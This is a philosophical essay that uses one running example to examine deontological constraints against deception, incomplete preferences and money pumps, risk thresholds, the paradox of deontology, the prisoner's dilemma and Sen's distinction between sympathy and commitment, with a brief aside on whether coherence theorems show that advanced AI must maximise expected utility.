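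A fraud could do even better than the proofreader. He tells Ana that he has hypnotised her to lie to Ben tomorrow, and offers to undo it for everything she owns. Even if she thinks there is only one chance in a billion that he is telling the truth, her lexical ranking makes her accept. If she instead used a penalty of 3, she would give up at most three billionths of a unit.

If the penalty for misleading Ben is infinite, any option with the slightest chance of misleading him has a utility of minus infinity. A careful letter with a one-in-a-million risk then scores the same as an outright lie, so once some risk is unavoidable, the penalty gives Ana no reason to be careful. This violates Independence as well as Continuity. Ana prefers a payoff of 10 to a payoff of 0, but if we mix each with the same small chance of misleading Ben, both mixtures score minus infinity and she no longer prefers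 either.

The fixed list of forbidden acts avoids both problems if it covers only deliberate lies, because Ana can always be certain that she isn't telling one. She would need another rule for acts that merely risk misleading him.

### Declining to rank Ben's lives

Ana might also hold back because she thinks it isn't for her to say whether Ben's life would go better in the city or at home, and so doesn't rank the two.

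This differs from thinking them equally good. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one job, such as an extra £10 a year for the city job, would make her prefer it. If she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates Completeness, the £10 may make no difference. In his example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar bill.

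Ana has to do something, but that doesn't show that she has a complete ranking. Nida-Rümelin argues roughly that it does, calling completeness a reasonable postulate for people who follow moral rules because they can't refuse to act. Thornley rejects such arguments. If Ana tosses a coin, we learn that she prefers neither option, but not whether a small improvement to one of them would have made her prefer it.

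The simplest money pump against her has two steps. Suppose Ben is travelling and has asked her to keep one of his offers open, and she is holding the home job. An agent offers to exchange it for the city job, and she has no preference against that, so she may accept. The agent then offers to exchange the city job for the home job at £500 a year less. She has no preference against this either, because £500 isn't enough to make the two jobs comparable. If she accepts both exchanges, Ben is left with the same home job at £500 a year less.

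Nothing forces her to accept both, though, and an exploiter who gives her the city job might simply be left with the home job. Gustafsson has a longer version that is meant to force her. The agent makes up to four offers, and Ana knows them all in advance:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home job less £500 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Home job less £1,000 | Goes on to offer 3 |
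| 3 | City job | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | City job less £500 | Keeps the home job |

At offer 4 she might take either option. At offer 3 she therefore takes the city job, because refusing might leave her with a worse version of it and could not get her anything she prefers. So offer 2 is in effect a choice between the home job less £1,000 and the city job, and she might take either. At offer 1, refusing might cost her £1,000 and can't lead to anything she prefers to losing £500, so she accepts and gives up £500 a year for a job she already had.

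Thornley's answer is that Ana can follow a simple policy of never taking an option she considers strictly worse than one she has already turned down. If she refuses the city job at offer 3, she won't take it for £500 less at offer 4, so she can safely refuse every offer and end up with the home job. The policy never makes her act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards.

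Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, Ana takes the plans that are still available and acceptable to her, rules out any that she likes strictly less than a plan available earlier, and picks one of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule and plans ahead avoids both forced losses and losses that its preferences merely permit. The proof covers cases with chance events and doesn't require fully transitive preferences, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

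Gustafsson doubts that Ana has any reason to follow such a policy. By offer 4, the full-price city job is gone, and he thinks she should treat it as a sunk cost and consider only the options still open. This is part of a wider dispute about whether it is rational to stick to a plan. But the policy constrains Ana less than most plans do, because it only settles choices that her preferences leave open. If she habitually follows it, the agent gets no money from her, whether or not rationality requires her to follow it.

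Another worry is that the policy might gradually make her behave as though she had a complete ranking, an effect called trammelling. Petersen argues that someone who picks a plan arbitrarily and then follows it hasn't formed a preference. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. For agents who don't foresee all their options, he proves that trammelling doesn't occur if no new options appear, and that otherwise it never exceeds a limit set by the number of mutually incomparable options. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely "frontloads" the trammelling, so that all of it happens at the start.

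A gap in Ana's ranking of Ben's possible lives removes one motive for steering him, but it doesn't forbid her to steer. If she can't rank the city against home, she probably can't rank a 90% chance of the city against a 50% chance either, so as far as Ben's welfare goes, lying to him is as permissible as informing him. She may also want him nearby for her own sake, so she still needs a rule against lying or a preference for honesty.

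### Are there any coherence theorems?

The dispute over preferential gaps matters beyond Ana's case because people in AI safety have often argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. They cite theorems that supposedly show that every other kind of agent risks following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If there were such theorems, a capable agent would have a strong reason to fill in its preferential gaps.

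Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither does Leonard Savage's, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments show how a bettor can guarantee himself a loss, but they constrain his beliefs, not his preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't establish them.

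That leaves money pump arguments, which, as Thornley points out, rest on substantive assumptions and are not theorems. He rejects the assumption that a capable agent wouldn't adopt a policy like the one about refused options. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on Completeness, so they are in doubt too. This is slightly overstated, because by Gustafsson's own account, neither the argument against cycles nor the one for a weak form of Independence needs Completeness.

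John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) answers the complaint that no coherence theorem exists. It assumes that the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and that the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. This setting leaves out much of what matters for restraint. If the final state records only which city Ben lives in, an agent with such values can't care whether it deceived him. To let the agent care, we would have to add a record of the lie to the state, and we would then be consequentialising again.

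Another reply is that Thornley has merely replaced the assumption of complete preferences with several others, since his agent needs foresight, a memory and a policy. An agent with a single gap in its preferences and a good memory may also be hard to distinguish from a maximiser. Both points seem fair, and they make it reasonable to expect many capable agents to behave roughly like maximisers. But they don't show that an agent must lose anything by declining to rank Ben's lives.

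### Paying someone else to lie

A rule that forbids Ana to lie still allows her to hire someone else to lie. Suppose a recruiter will, for a fee, tell Ben that the city job has no drawbacks. If Ana says nothing, the chance that Ben moves rises to 90%. Hiring the recruiter is then worth 1.8 to Ana before the fee, while informing Ben herself is worth 0.9, so she would pay up to 0.9. Without the rule, she could have told the lie herself at a cost of 0.1.

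This isn't a money pump by Ana's own ranking, because she would rather have less money and have the recruiter lie to Ben than lie to him herself. But that won't much reassure someone who cares about Ben, since he is deceived either way and Ana's scruple has only enriched the recruiter.

She can extend the rule to lies she pays for, but then she might fund a firm she suspects will hire a liar. If she extends it to every lie her actions might help to cause, she can hardly act, since almost anything she does might eventually lead someone to lie. It seems better to look at why she pays. If she scores her acts with Ben's choice held at 30%, as a path-specific objective would have her do, hiring the recruiter is worth 0.6 minus the fee, and silence is worth 0.6. She then gains nothing from a lie that works by changing Ben's choice, however many intermediaries she uses.

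How vulnerable Ana is to threats depends on what her rule covers. If a blackmailer says he will lie to Ben unless she pays, a rule against lying gives him no leverage over her, because the lie would be his. He does have leverage if she wants to minimise the number of lies anyone tells Ben, and if she puts that aim above everything else, there is no limit to what he can make her give up. Her honesty can still weaken her when she bargains. If the other side knows that she never bluffs, and she doesn't claim to have a better offer, they can guess that she has none and press her harder.

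A coherent agent can pay a blackmailer. Anyone who maximises expected utility will give up 1 to avoid losing 3, if doing so has no further consequences. The recruiter who merely sells Ana a service leaves her no worse off than if he had never come, since she can refuse it. If he had first arranged for the honest account of the job to be a disaster so that he could sell her a way out, he would be doing what the blackmailer does, and it would work even on people with no scruples.

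### Removing the rule

Ana may also find a way to get rid of her rule. Suppose she ranks all her acts by payoff and then takes the best one that isn't a lie. Taking a pill that removes her scruples isn't a lie, so her rule permits it. The pill would let her hide the drawback tomorrow for a payoff of 1.7 instead of informing Ben for 0.9, so she would pay up to 0.8 for it. This isn't a money pump, because she gets what she pays for, but her restraint lasts only until she finds a permitted way to end it.

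Ana could add the pill to her list of forbidden acts, but she would also have to think of hypnosis, bad company and every other way of losing her scruples. If her ranking included honesty, she wouldn't need the longer list. Her current ranking would then value the lie that follows from taking the pill at −1.3 and the alternative at 0.9, so she wouldn't take the pill even if it were free.

This works only if the penalty covers her future lies. Hammerton distinguishes rules that give an agent the same aim at every moment from rules whose aim changes with time. If Ana minds only the lies she tells today, she can take the pill this evening without regret and lie to Ben in the morning.

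## Does the restraint hold under risk, or when one breach would prevent several?

A rule against deceiving Ben may limit what Ana herself does now, or it may require her to keep the total number of lies down, counting tomorrow's lies as much as today's and other people's as much as her own. These two kinds of rule lead to different choices when one deception would prevent several. Either kind also has to cover acts that might deceive Ben but probably won't.

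### Limits and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utilitarianism of rights, whose followers try to minimise total rights violations. They might punish a man they know is innocent to calm a mob that was about to kill several people. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints. A side constraint limits how Ana may pursue any goal, but doesn't require her to minimise violations overall. If she may not deceive Ben, she may not do so even to save other people from deception. Philosophers call moral theories that contain such constraints deontological.

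Philip Pettit draws a similar contrast between promoting a value and honouring it. Ana promotes honesty if she does whatever leads to the most honesty overall. She honours it if she is honest in her own dealings, even when a lie would produce more honesty elsewhere. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) argues that honouring is promotion with a different target, so someone who honours respect is promoting her own delivery of respect. This seems to miss a difference. If deceiving Ben today would somehow make Ana more respectful for the next twenty years, she would deceive him if she wanted to deliver as much respect as possible, but not if she honoured respect.

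Pettit also thinks that promoters should consider more than lies and their effects. When Ana acts out of respect for Ben, she gives him something he wouldn't get if she told him the truth only because it happened to move him towards the city. A promoter can therefore value the disposition that makes Ana's honesty reliable, but would still give it up if doing so secured more respect for other people.

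### A small chance of misleading Ben

Ana could mislead Ben without lying to him. She might misremember the salary, and even her silence could lead him to assume the job has no drawbacks. If an absolute ban on misleading him covers every act that might do so, it forbids everything, including silence, but if it covers only acts that are certain to mislead him, it forbids almost nothing.

An obvious repair is to set a limit. Suppose Ana may do anything that carries less than a 5% risk of misleading Ben. She has heard that the city firm pays a yearly bonus and that it never asks for weekend work. Each story has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, so she may pass on either. But the chance that at least one of them misleads him is

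1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784

or 7.84%, so she may not pass on both. After seventeen such stories, she would more probably than not have told him something false.

If Ana applies the limit to each act separately, she can get round it by dividing a risky act into small ones. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines someone who knows he may not shoot at Mary with four bullets in a six-chamber gun, and who wonders whether he could instead fire 220 guns at her, each with one bullet in two hundred chambers. Each shot carries a risk of only 0.5%, but the chance that at least one will fire a bullet is about 67%, the same as for one shot from the six-chamber gun. If Ana applies the limit to the total instead, the story about the bonus uses up most of it and leaves room for a further risk of only about 1%, so she would soon have to stop talking to Ben.

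Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem with a harder case. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Someone who thinks that we may kill an attacker but never an innocent person needs to know whether he is doing it on purpose, and she can't find out. Suppose she may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is no more than 5%, and it is 4%. A second skier on another slope threatens ten more people and is just as likely to be innocent. She may shoot either skier, but if she shoots both, the chance that she kills an innocent person is 7.84%, which is over the limit. If she also has a duty to save people whenever she is permitted to, she must shoot each skier but must not shoot both.

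### Whose risk it is

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if he is innocent, and the risk that he is innocent is 4%, which is below the limit. No single person faces the combined risk of 7.84%, so nobody has a claim against it, and she may shoot both. This helps explain why we accept criminal courts, which will almost certainly convict some innocent people over the years, but would never accept a system that reduced wrongful convictions by punishing one woman who was almost certainly innocent.

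A limit on each person's risk takes no account of the total risk, however large it becomes. Tenenbaum imagines that his car contains a virus that will spread around the world if he drives to buy running shoes. The virus will kill the one person who isn't immune when it reaches them, and that could be anyone. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far below any sensible limit, but somebody will almost certainly die. It would be wrong for him to drive to the shop, but it is hard to explain why if we consider only one person's claim at a time.

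The reply also does not help Ana, because Ben hears both of her stories. If his claim covers each story separately, the risks can grow without limit. If it covers everything she tells him, her allowance runs out as before.

Seth Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that moral philosophers have paid too little attention to uncertainty. He lets the force of a constraint vary with probability. In the simplest version, Ana subtracts 3 for misleading Ben, so she subtracts 0.12 for a 4% risk of misleading him. If each story is worth 0.2 to him, she may tell him one or both, because two stories are worth 0.4 and she subtracts only 0.24. Expected penalties add up in the same way as expected benefits, so judging the acts one at a time no longer conflicts with judging them as a pair.

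Lazar's own theory is more cautious. According to Tenenbaum, it holds that a favourable balance is sufficient but not necessary for an act to be permissible. For example, a man has promised to buy something for his wife but can't remember what. Yogurt is the most likely item, though not very likely, and a plain calculation might oblige him to buy it. On Lazar's view he may buy it, but the calculation doesn't show that he must.

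Lazar gives up the absolute ban, since a large enough gain can outweigh even a certain deception. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why absolutists find this hard to avoid. They want good results to justify small risks of violating a duty but never large ones. Yet if some gain outweighs a small risk, it seems a bigger gain should outweigh a bigger risk. Barrington's model gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts before the agent compares the rest. This protects the ban, but the agent still has to decide where to set the filter.

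### What kind of act it is

Tenenbaum rejects the calculation altogether. He thinks deontological rules apply to kinds of action, such as killing someone, endangering someone or imposing a trivial risk, and that an increase in risk matters when it turns one kind of action into another. One rule might forbid killing, another might allow endangering people only for a very significant good, and a third might allow trivial risks for small goods. The differences between these kinds are real, even though their boundaries are vague. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be in more danger than someone he fires at from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering someone in the sense that matters morally.

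What a person knows also affects which actions are open to him. A host with a vegetarian guest must cook a vegetarian meal. If he isn't sure about her diet, the rule requires him to ask her rather than estimate the odds that she's vegetarian from her having grown up in Texas. If he can't ask, he can no longer knowingly cook what she eats, but he can still try to cook something she eats, which is a different action with its own rule.

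This seems the best of the three replies for Ana. She could perform three different kinds of act: telling Ben that the firm pays a bonus when she knows it does, stating a rumour as fact, or repeating the rumour with a warning that she hasn't checked it. She can ring the firm or admit her doubt, and may then tell him both stories without adding up percentages. Unlike someone deciding whether to shoot a skier, a speaker can nearly always pass on her uncertainty along with the information.

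But Tenenbaum has to accept that a series of acts may be wrong even though each act is permissible. He imagines taking his dog to an office where one colleague is severely allergic. The dog could harm the colleague only if they were stuck in a lift together, so an occasional visit is fine. If he then becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, no single trip is riskier than before, but he is now endangering his colleague. He may still bring the dog now and then. Tenenbaum defends this by comparing it to cycling in heavy traffic, which may be sensible on the night of a concert but foolish as a daily habit for ten years. So even if each remark was innocent, Ana can't infer that the conversation was.

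Tenenbaum's view also makes knowledge depend on the stakes. The owner of a placid llama may let a girl stroke it for money, because he knows that it won't spit. If he then hears that she is dangerously allergic to llama saliva, he is no longer permitted to let her, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. Tenenbaum explains this by saying that the owner no longer counts as knowing that it won't spit. Someone who thinks that knowledge depends only on evidence will find it simpler to explain the change by the greater possible harm.

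### One lie to prevent five

Now suppose that Ana is certain what will happen. A recruiter wants to borrow Ben's address book to deceive five of Ben's colleagues. Ben trusts the recruiter and won't listen to a warning, so Ana can protect the five only by telling Ben a lie that makes him keep the book. Her lie would be as serious as each of the five deceptions it would prevent.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would prevent several equally objectionable acts and make no other moral difference. If Ana refuses to lie because deception is bad, she seems to have a stronger reason to prevent five deceptions than to avoid one. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Bruns (2021) observes that such constraints match widely shared moral intuitions, so giving them up would mean revising a good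 deal of ordinary morality.

One answer is that the rule gives each person a different aim. Ana's aim is to avoid lying herself, and she achieves it by refusing. But this leaves open why it should matter so much to her that a lie is her own. Eric Mack, in *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints*, objects to Thomas Nagel's version of this answer. In Mack's example, Brown can stop White from killing two bystanders only by killing a third. If Brown's own killing is especially bad for Brown, that may explain his squeamishness, but not why he would wrong the third bystander. Likewise, if Ana lied to Ben, his complaint would be about what she did to him, not about her record.

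In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) raises a related objection to recasting constraints as rankings of outcomes. He thinks consequentialism is attractive because of an outcome-based view of action that doesn't distinguish killing from letting die. Someone who ranks outcomes by who did the killing has given up that view, and with it the ranking's appeal.

A more promising approach starts from Ben's claim against Ana that she not deceive him. His colleagues have the same claim against the recruiter. They may also have a claim to Ana's help, but presumably only to help she can give without wronging someone else. This explains why Ana owes Ben an answer, but not why his one claim should take priority over what five people need.

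Frances Kamm uses the idea of inviolability to try to explain why Ana may not deceive Ben, even to stop the recruiter from lying to five of his colleagues. If she may deceive him to prevent more deceptions, others may deceive anyone for that purpose, including the five colleagues. If she may not, everyone has a higher status, which depends on what others may do to them, not on what actually happens to them. The recruiter can therefore violate that status by lying to the five, but he can't remove it. By refusing, Ana doesn't treat Ben as more important than his colleagues, since the same rule would protect any of them in his place.

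Critics answer that people also have the status of someone whom others must protect. A morality that permitted the lie would make people less inviolable but give them a stronger claim to others' help, and Kamm needs to show that inviolability matters more. McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology*, challenge her attempt to base constraints on a value at all. They prefer the traditional defence associated with W. D. Ross, on which what is right is independent of what is good. On this view the rule was never a means of reducing something bad, so Scheffler's question doesn't arise, but its defenders have less to say to someone who doesn't already accept the rule.

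### What a bystander should hope for

If the rule gives Ana an aim of her own, other people might still hope that she breaks it. Kieran Setiya's *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) argues instead that if you shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, you generally shouldn't want anyone else to do so either. On this view, if Ben's sister learns that a cousin could tell Ben the protective lie, she should hope that the cousin keeps quiet. Richard Yetter Chappell found this point convincing in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017).

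Setiya concludes that even a consequentialist may refuse to kill one person to prevent several killings. He defines consequentialists as people who believe that we should perform the act whose consequences we should prefer, and that the consequences we should prefer are the same for everyone. If everyone should prefer that the cousin keep quiet, his silence meets both conditions. Chappell, in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), calls this definition both too strong and too weak.

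It isn't obvious how to rank outcomes so that five deceptions come out better than one. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* describes a ranking that gives the most weight to reducing protective breaches, which are those committed to prevent other breaches, and less weight to reducing the total number of breaches. But suppose five of Ben's friends are each about to tell a protective lie, and Ana can stop them all by telling one herself. This ranking favours her lie. We could add a special aversion to breaches that prevent protective breaches, but the same problem would then arise one level up. A defender of Setiya can avoid the regress by judging each choice separately and not adding wrong acts together.

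Chappell has since developed a new paradox, which he published in 2025 and summarises in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. He calls a constraint robust if bystanders, too, should generally want people to respect it, and quiet if it gives a reason only to the person whose act it is. His argument against robust constraints compares four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens |
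|---|---|
| Five Killings | The agent refrains, and murderers kill five people |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | The agent kills one person, and the five survive |
| Failed Prevention | The agent kills one person, and the murderers still kill the five |
| Six Killings | Murderers kill six people |

Suppose an impartial bystander's wish for one fewer murder has a strength of 1. If the constraint is robust, she may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But once the agent has killed the one, the bystander should want very much for the five to survive, so she should prefer success (One Killing to Prevent Five) to failure (Failed Prevention) by more than 1. Chappell also assumes that Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. Together, these imply that she may prefer Five Killings to Six Killings by more than 1. But these differ by exactly one murder, so the preference should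 have a strength of 1.

One reply is that Failed Prevention is worse than Six Killings. Suppose the bystander scores an ordinary murder as −1 and a killing meant to prevent others as −6. If the agent refrains and the five are murdered, the outcome scores −5. If he kills one person and saves the five, it scores −6. Failed Prevention scores −11 and Six Killings −6, so the contradiction disappears. She prefers that the agent refrain, but if he doesn't, she still wants the five to survive. However, she now minds one well-meant killing more than five malicious murders, and she would favour the killing if it prevented seven. No finite score would make her oppose it however many murders it prevented.

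Another reply is to accept that constraints are "quiet", meaning that they restrict what Ana does but not what she hopes others will do. She then refuses to lie to Ben but hopes that the cousin will. Her preferences can be coherent, because she cares specially about what she does herself. Chappell thinks this view has serious drawbacks. If people have a dignity that demands respect, it seems odd that bystanders should be glad when someone violates it. Ana would also have no reason to want others to follow her morality, and if she persuaded the cousin to be as honest as she is, she would be working against her own hopes.

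A commenter on Chappell's article replied that a believer in quiet constraints could still recommend them to everyone, because violations rarely lead to a better outcome and people who think they have found an exception are often wrong. Chappell broadly agreed, but added that the believer would have to check when this advice serves her goals, and he doubted that it would in public policy.

### When all the lies are Ana's own

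Christa Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) concerns the case where the agent would commit all the breaches herself. Suppose Ana knows that she will lose her nerve at tomorrow's meeting and tell Ben's colleagues five lies, unless she lies to Ben today to get out of it. She can't refuse on the ground that someone else would be telling the other lies. If her aim is to tell as few lies as possible, she should lie to Ben.

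In this case, the ranking that stopped her taking a pill to remove her scruples leads her to lie. It gives a penalty of 3 to each of her lies, now or later, so she tells one lie today, with a penalty of 3, to avoid telling five tomorrow, with a penalty of 15. If she counts only today's lies, she won't lie to Ben, but then she again has no objection to the pill.

She can escape the problem by applying the rule to her plans instead of counting lies, so that she never adopts a plan that includes a deliberate lie. This rules out taking the pill so that she can deceive Ben tomorrow, as well as lying today to avoid lying tomorrow. She can either go to the meeting and tell the truth or find an honest excuse for staying away.

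If she is sure that she will give in tomorrow and that only a lie to Ben today could prevent it, the rule still forbids that lie. She may then tell five lies instead of one, and regret it. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't make the rule contradictory. The rule forbids today's lie and each of tomorrow's five, and she breaks it tomorrow because she is weak. The case is harder if her past self has already done everything needed, for instance by scheduling five misleading emails that she can stop only by tricking Ben out of a password. She will then have no chance tomorrow to choose honesty. It still seems wrong to trick Ben in order to undo her own earlier mistake, and his claim against her explains why better than any aim of hers does.

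### Restraint that yields

Ana might instead refuse to deceive Ben unless the consequences of refusing would be bad enough. Nozick left open whether constraints may be broken to avoid a moral catastrophe, and many deontologists think they may. Cook notes that philosophers call this position moderate deontology or, perhaps more often, threshold deontology. The threshold concerns how bad things will be if Ana refuses, whereas the 5% limit concerned the chance that she wrongs Ben.

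| Objection | Absolute restraint | Restraint that yields at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Every act carries some risk | Needs a separate rule for acts that are merely risky | Can weigh the risk against the gain |
| Small risks add up | Can confine the ban to what Ana knowingly does | Can add up expected costs, but meets the problem again if it uses a limit |
| One lie would prevent five | Must justify refusing whatever the number | Must justify refusing only below the threshold |
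| Bystanders should hope for the breach | Must be quiet, or mind the breach more than any number of others | Can be robust if a bystander minds the breach several times as much as an ordinary one |

A threshold can restrict which gains count, so that Ana would lie to prevent a massacre but never for a bonus, however big. This makes it different from a large penalty, which any big enough gain outweighs.

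The threshold has to lie somewhere, though. If Ana may deceive Ben to prevent a hundred deceptions but not to prevent ninety-nine, the hundredth determines whether she may deceive him, and nothing about its victim explains why. A vague boundary makes the change less abrupt, and Tenenbaum's account of endangering people suggests that we can accept vague boundaries in morality. But a vague boundary doesn't remove Scheffler's question, because below it Ana still refuses to commit one wrong to prevent many. Absolute restraint has no threshold, but it requires Ana to let any disaster happen rather than tell Ben a lie that he might well forgive.

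Being willing to lie to prevent more lies also gives blackmailers leverage that they wouldn't have over someone who followed a plain rule against lying. A man could get Ana to deceive Ben by threatening to deceive a hundred people if she refuses, as long as she believes him and thinks a hundred is enough to justify the lie. This would work even if he were bluffing. She could refuse to count harms that people threaten in order to make her lie, but she would then have to treat his threat differently from a stranger's warning about what he will do, although the same hundred people are at risk in both cases.

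## How does a cooperative commitment differ from an instrumental one?

Two people may have been honest with Ben for years for different reasons. One has an instrumental commitment, because she is honest only because, and only while, honesty serves her other aims. The other has a cooperative commitment and would stay honest even if a lie served her other aims better. Their records look the same, so to tell them apart Ben has to consider what would make each of them stop being honest.

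### What would make her stop

Would Ana still be honest if Ben could never find out about a lie, if they were about to part for good, or if he could no longer retaliate? Would she still be honest if someone gave her a clever new argument for lying?

We can put these questions to a standard example from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ben has moved to the city, where he and Ana both look for freelance work. Each Monday for five weeks, they give each other a tip about a job, and each tip can be honest or misleading. After that Ben goes abroad and they will have no further dealings. These are the payoffs for each week, with Ana's first:

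| | Ben is honest | Ben misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana misleads | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other does, each gets more by misleading, yet both do better if both are honest than if both mislead.

Suppose they care only about their own payoffs, and each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In week 5 they have no later dealings to protect, so both mislead. In week 4 they know that both will mislead in week 5 whatever they do now, so honesty gains them nothing and they mislead then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to weeks 3, 2 and 1. Each ends up with 5 in total, when each could have had 15.

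An instrumental Ana will cooperate for longer if she thinks Ben is less calculating. Suppose he is honest in the first week and then copies whatever she did the week before. She gets 15 if she is honest throughout, 9 if she misleads him throughout, 15 if she starts misleading him in week 4, and 17 if she misleads him only in week 5. So she is honest for the first four weeks, exactly as a committed friend would be, and misleads him in the fifth.

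If they don't know when Ben will leave, her honesty depends on how likely they are to meet again. If he would mislead her every week after a single lie, honesty is at least as good as lying as long as each week has at least an even chance of being followed by another. If that chance falls to 40%, honesty is worth 3/0.6, or 5, and lying now is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6, or about 5.7. Bad news about Ben's visa could lower the chance enough to make her lie.

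The other changes have similar effects. If Ben couldn't tell a misleading tip from an unlucky one, her lies wouldn't affect his later behaviour, so she would mislead him every week for a total of 25. She would do the same if he noticed but had to keep giving her honest tips anyway. If she planned to be honest for four weeks, but then learned the backward induction argument and became convinced that Ben had accepted it, she would start misleading him at once.

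The philosopher Peter Railton doubts for a similar reason that repeated games can give a selfish person a reason to be moral. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he observes that such a person would probably do even better by cunningly mixing compliance with cheating.

A committed Ana is honest in all five weeks if Ben is. She may stop if he misleads her, since people often make their commitments conditional on how the other person behaves, as Gauthier's constrained maximiser does. But she doesn't stop just because stopping would be to her advantage. She can also listen to arguments, and may reasonably leave out the drawback if someone shows her that the firm has fixed it or that Ben has asked not to hear about it. She fails the last test only if she gives way to an argument showing merely that a lie would serve her other aims.

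### Sympathy and commitment

Someone who is simply fond of Ben can also pass most of these tests. Suppose Ana values each unit Ben gets at 0.7 of a unit to herself. In the last week, if Ben is honest, being honest is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3, or 5.1, to her, and misleading him is worth 5. So she is honest, even though he could never find out or retaliate if she misled him.

But when they discussed the two jobs, Ana expected that hiding the drawback would raise Ben's welfare from 8.0 to 9.6, so the more she cared about him, the more reason she had to lie. We therefore also need to ask whether she would refrain from lying even if the lie would benefit him.

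Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment, two motives that economists had tended to treat as one. Ana acts from sympathy if Ben's welfare affects her own, so that she is happier when he does well. She acts from commitment if she chooses an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have taken. In Sen's example, someone who feels sick at hearing that others are being tortured has sympathy for them. Someone who feels no worse, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, has a commitment.

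*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) says that Sen's essay targets a narrow view of rationality, which he found in Francis Edgeworth's principle that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sympathy mostly fits this view, because a sympathetic person can help others while doing what is best for herself. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, adds that Sen's essay contains two types of sympathy, one that is only a feeling and one that moves people to act. With the first type, Ana might be miserable about Ben's prospects and do nothing for him.

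In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen went further and separated three assumptions about a self-interested person: that her welfare depends only on her own circumstances, that her only goal is her own welfare, and that she makes each choice in pursuit of her own goals. Sympathy conflicts with the first assumption. Commitment can conflict with the other two, because someone may act against her own ranking of outcomes out of regard for what other people are trying to do. Commitment of this kind comes closest to Ana's restraint. She wants Ben to take the city job, for his sake as well as hers, but she doesn't choose the act that would make it most likely.

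### Is a commitment just another preference?

An economist may reply that if Ana chose to be honest, she must have preferred honesty, all things considered. Hans Bernhard Schmid (2009), in *Lending a Hand*, calls this kind of reply a defensive strategy. When people are less selfish than the standard model predicts, its defenders add new preferences, such as a wish to help others or to punish unfairness even when this leaves them worse off, and keep the rest of the theory unchanged. Ana's penalty of 3 for deceiving Ben was a preference of this sort.

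Sen answers that we can define preference so that people always act on it, but that we then expect too much of a single ranking. It has to represent what Ana chooses, what is in her interest, how well off she is and what she thinks she should do. Someone who saw no difference between these would be the "rational fool" of his title. Sen suggests giving people several rankings, and a further ranking of those rankings. Ana could rank her options by her own payoff, by Ben's welfare and by honesty, and judge that she should act on the ranking by honesty. We can then say that honesty lowers her payoff by 0.8, from 1.7 to 0.9. If her only ranking already includes honesty, we can't work out this loss, because we have no separate measure of her interests.

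Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with much of Sen's criticism but not with his remedy. He would keep a single conception of preference and ask economists to analyse the many factors that determine it. This usage seems reasonable, and the stopping tests still work under it. Ana's wish not to lie and her wish not to be caught lying are both preferences, but only the first keeps her honest when nobody can catch her.

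Schmid questions the objection's assumption that we must always explain an action by the agent's own desires. He retells a story by the economist Herbert Gintis, who was struggling to open the door of a conference building when a passer-by pressed the button for him and left without waiting for thanks. On the usual explanation, she wanted to satisfy his wish to get in. Philip Kitcher and others see no puzzle here, because they think altruists are ordinary agents with nicer desires than most. Schmid accepts this for many cases, but thinks some quick, unreflective help may have a simpler explanation, and that the passer-by may have pressed the button because Gintis wanted the door open. The action would still be hers, because she controlled it and was responsible for it.

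Schmid asks only that we give this explanation the benefit of the doubt. Evidence probably can't settle the matter, because we can always credit the passer-by with a momentary wish to help. But many people would explain their honesty in the same way. If Ana were asked why she mentioned the drawback, she might say that Ben wanted to know, and consider that a complete answer.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

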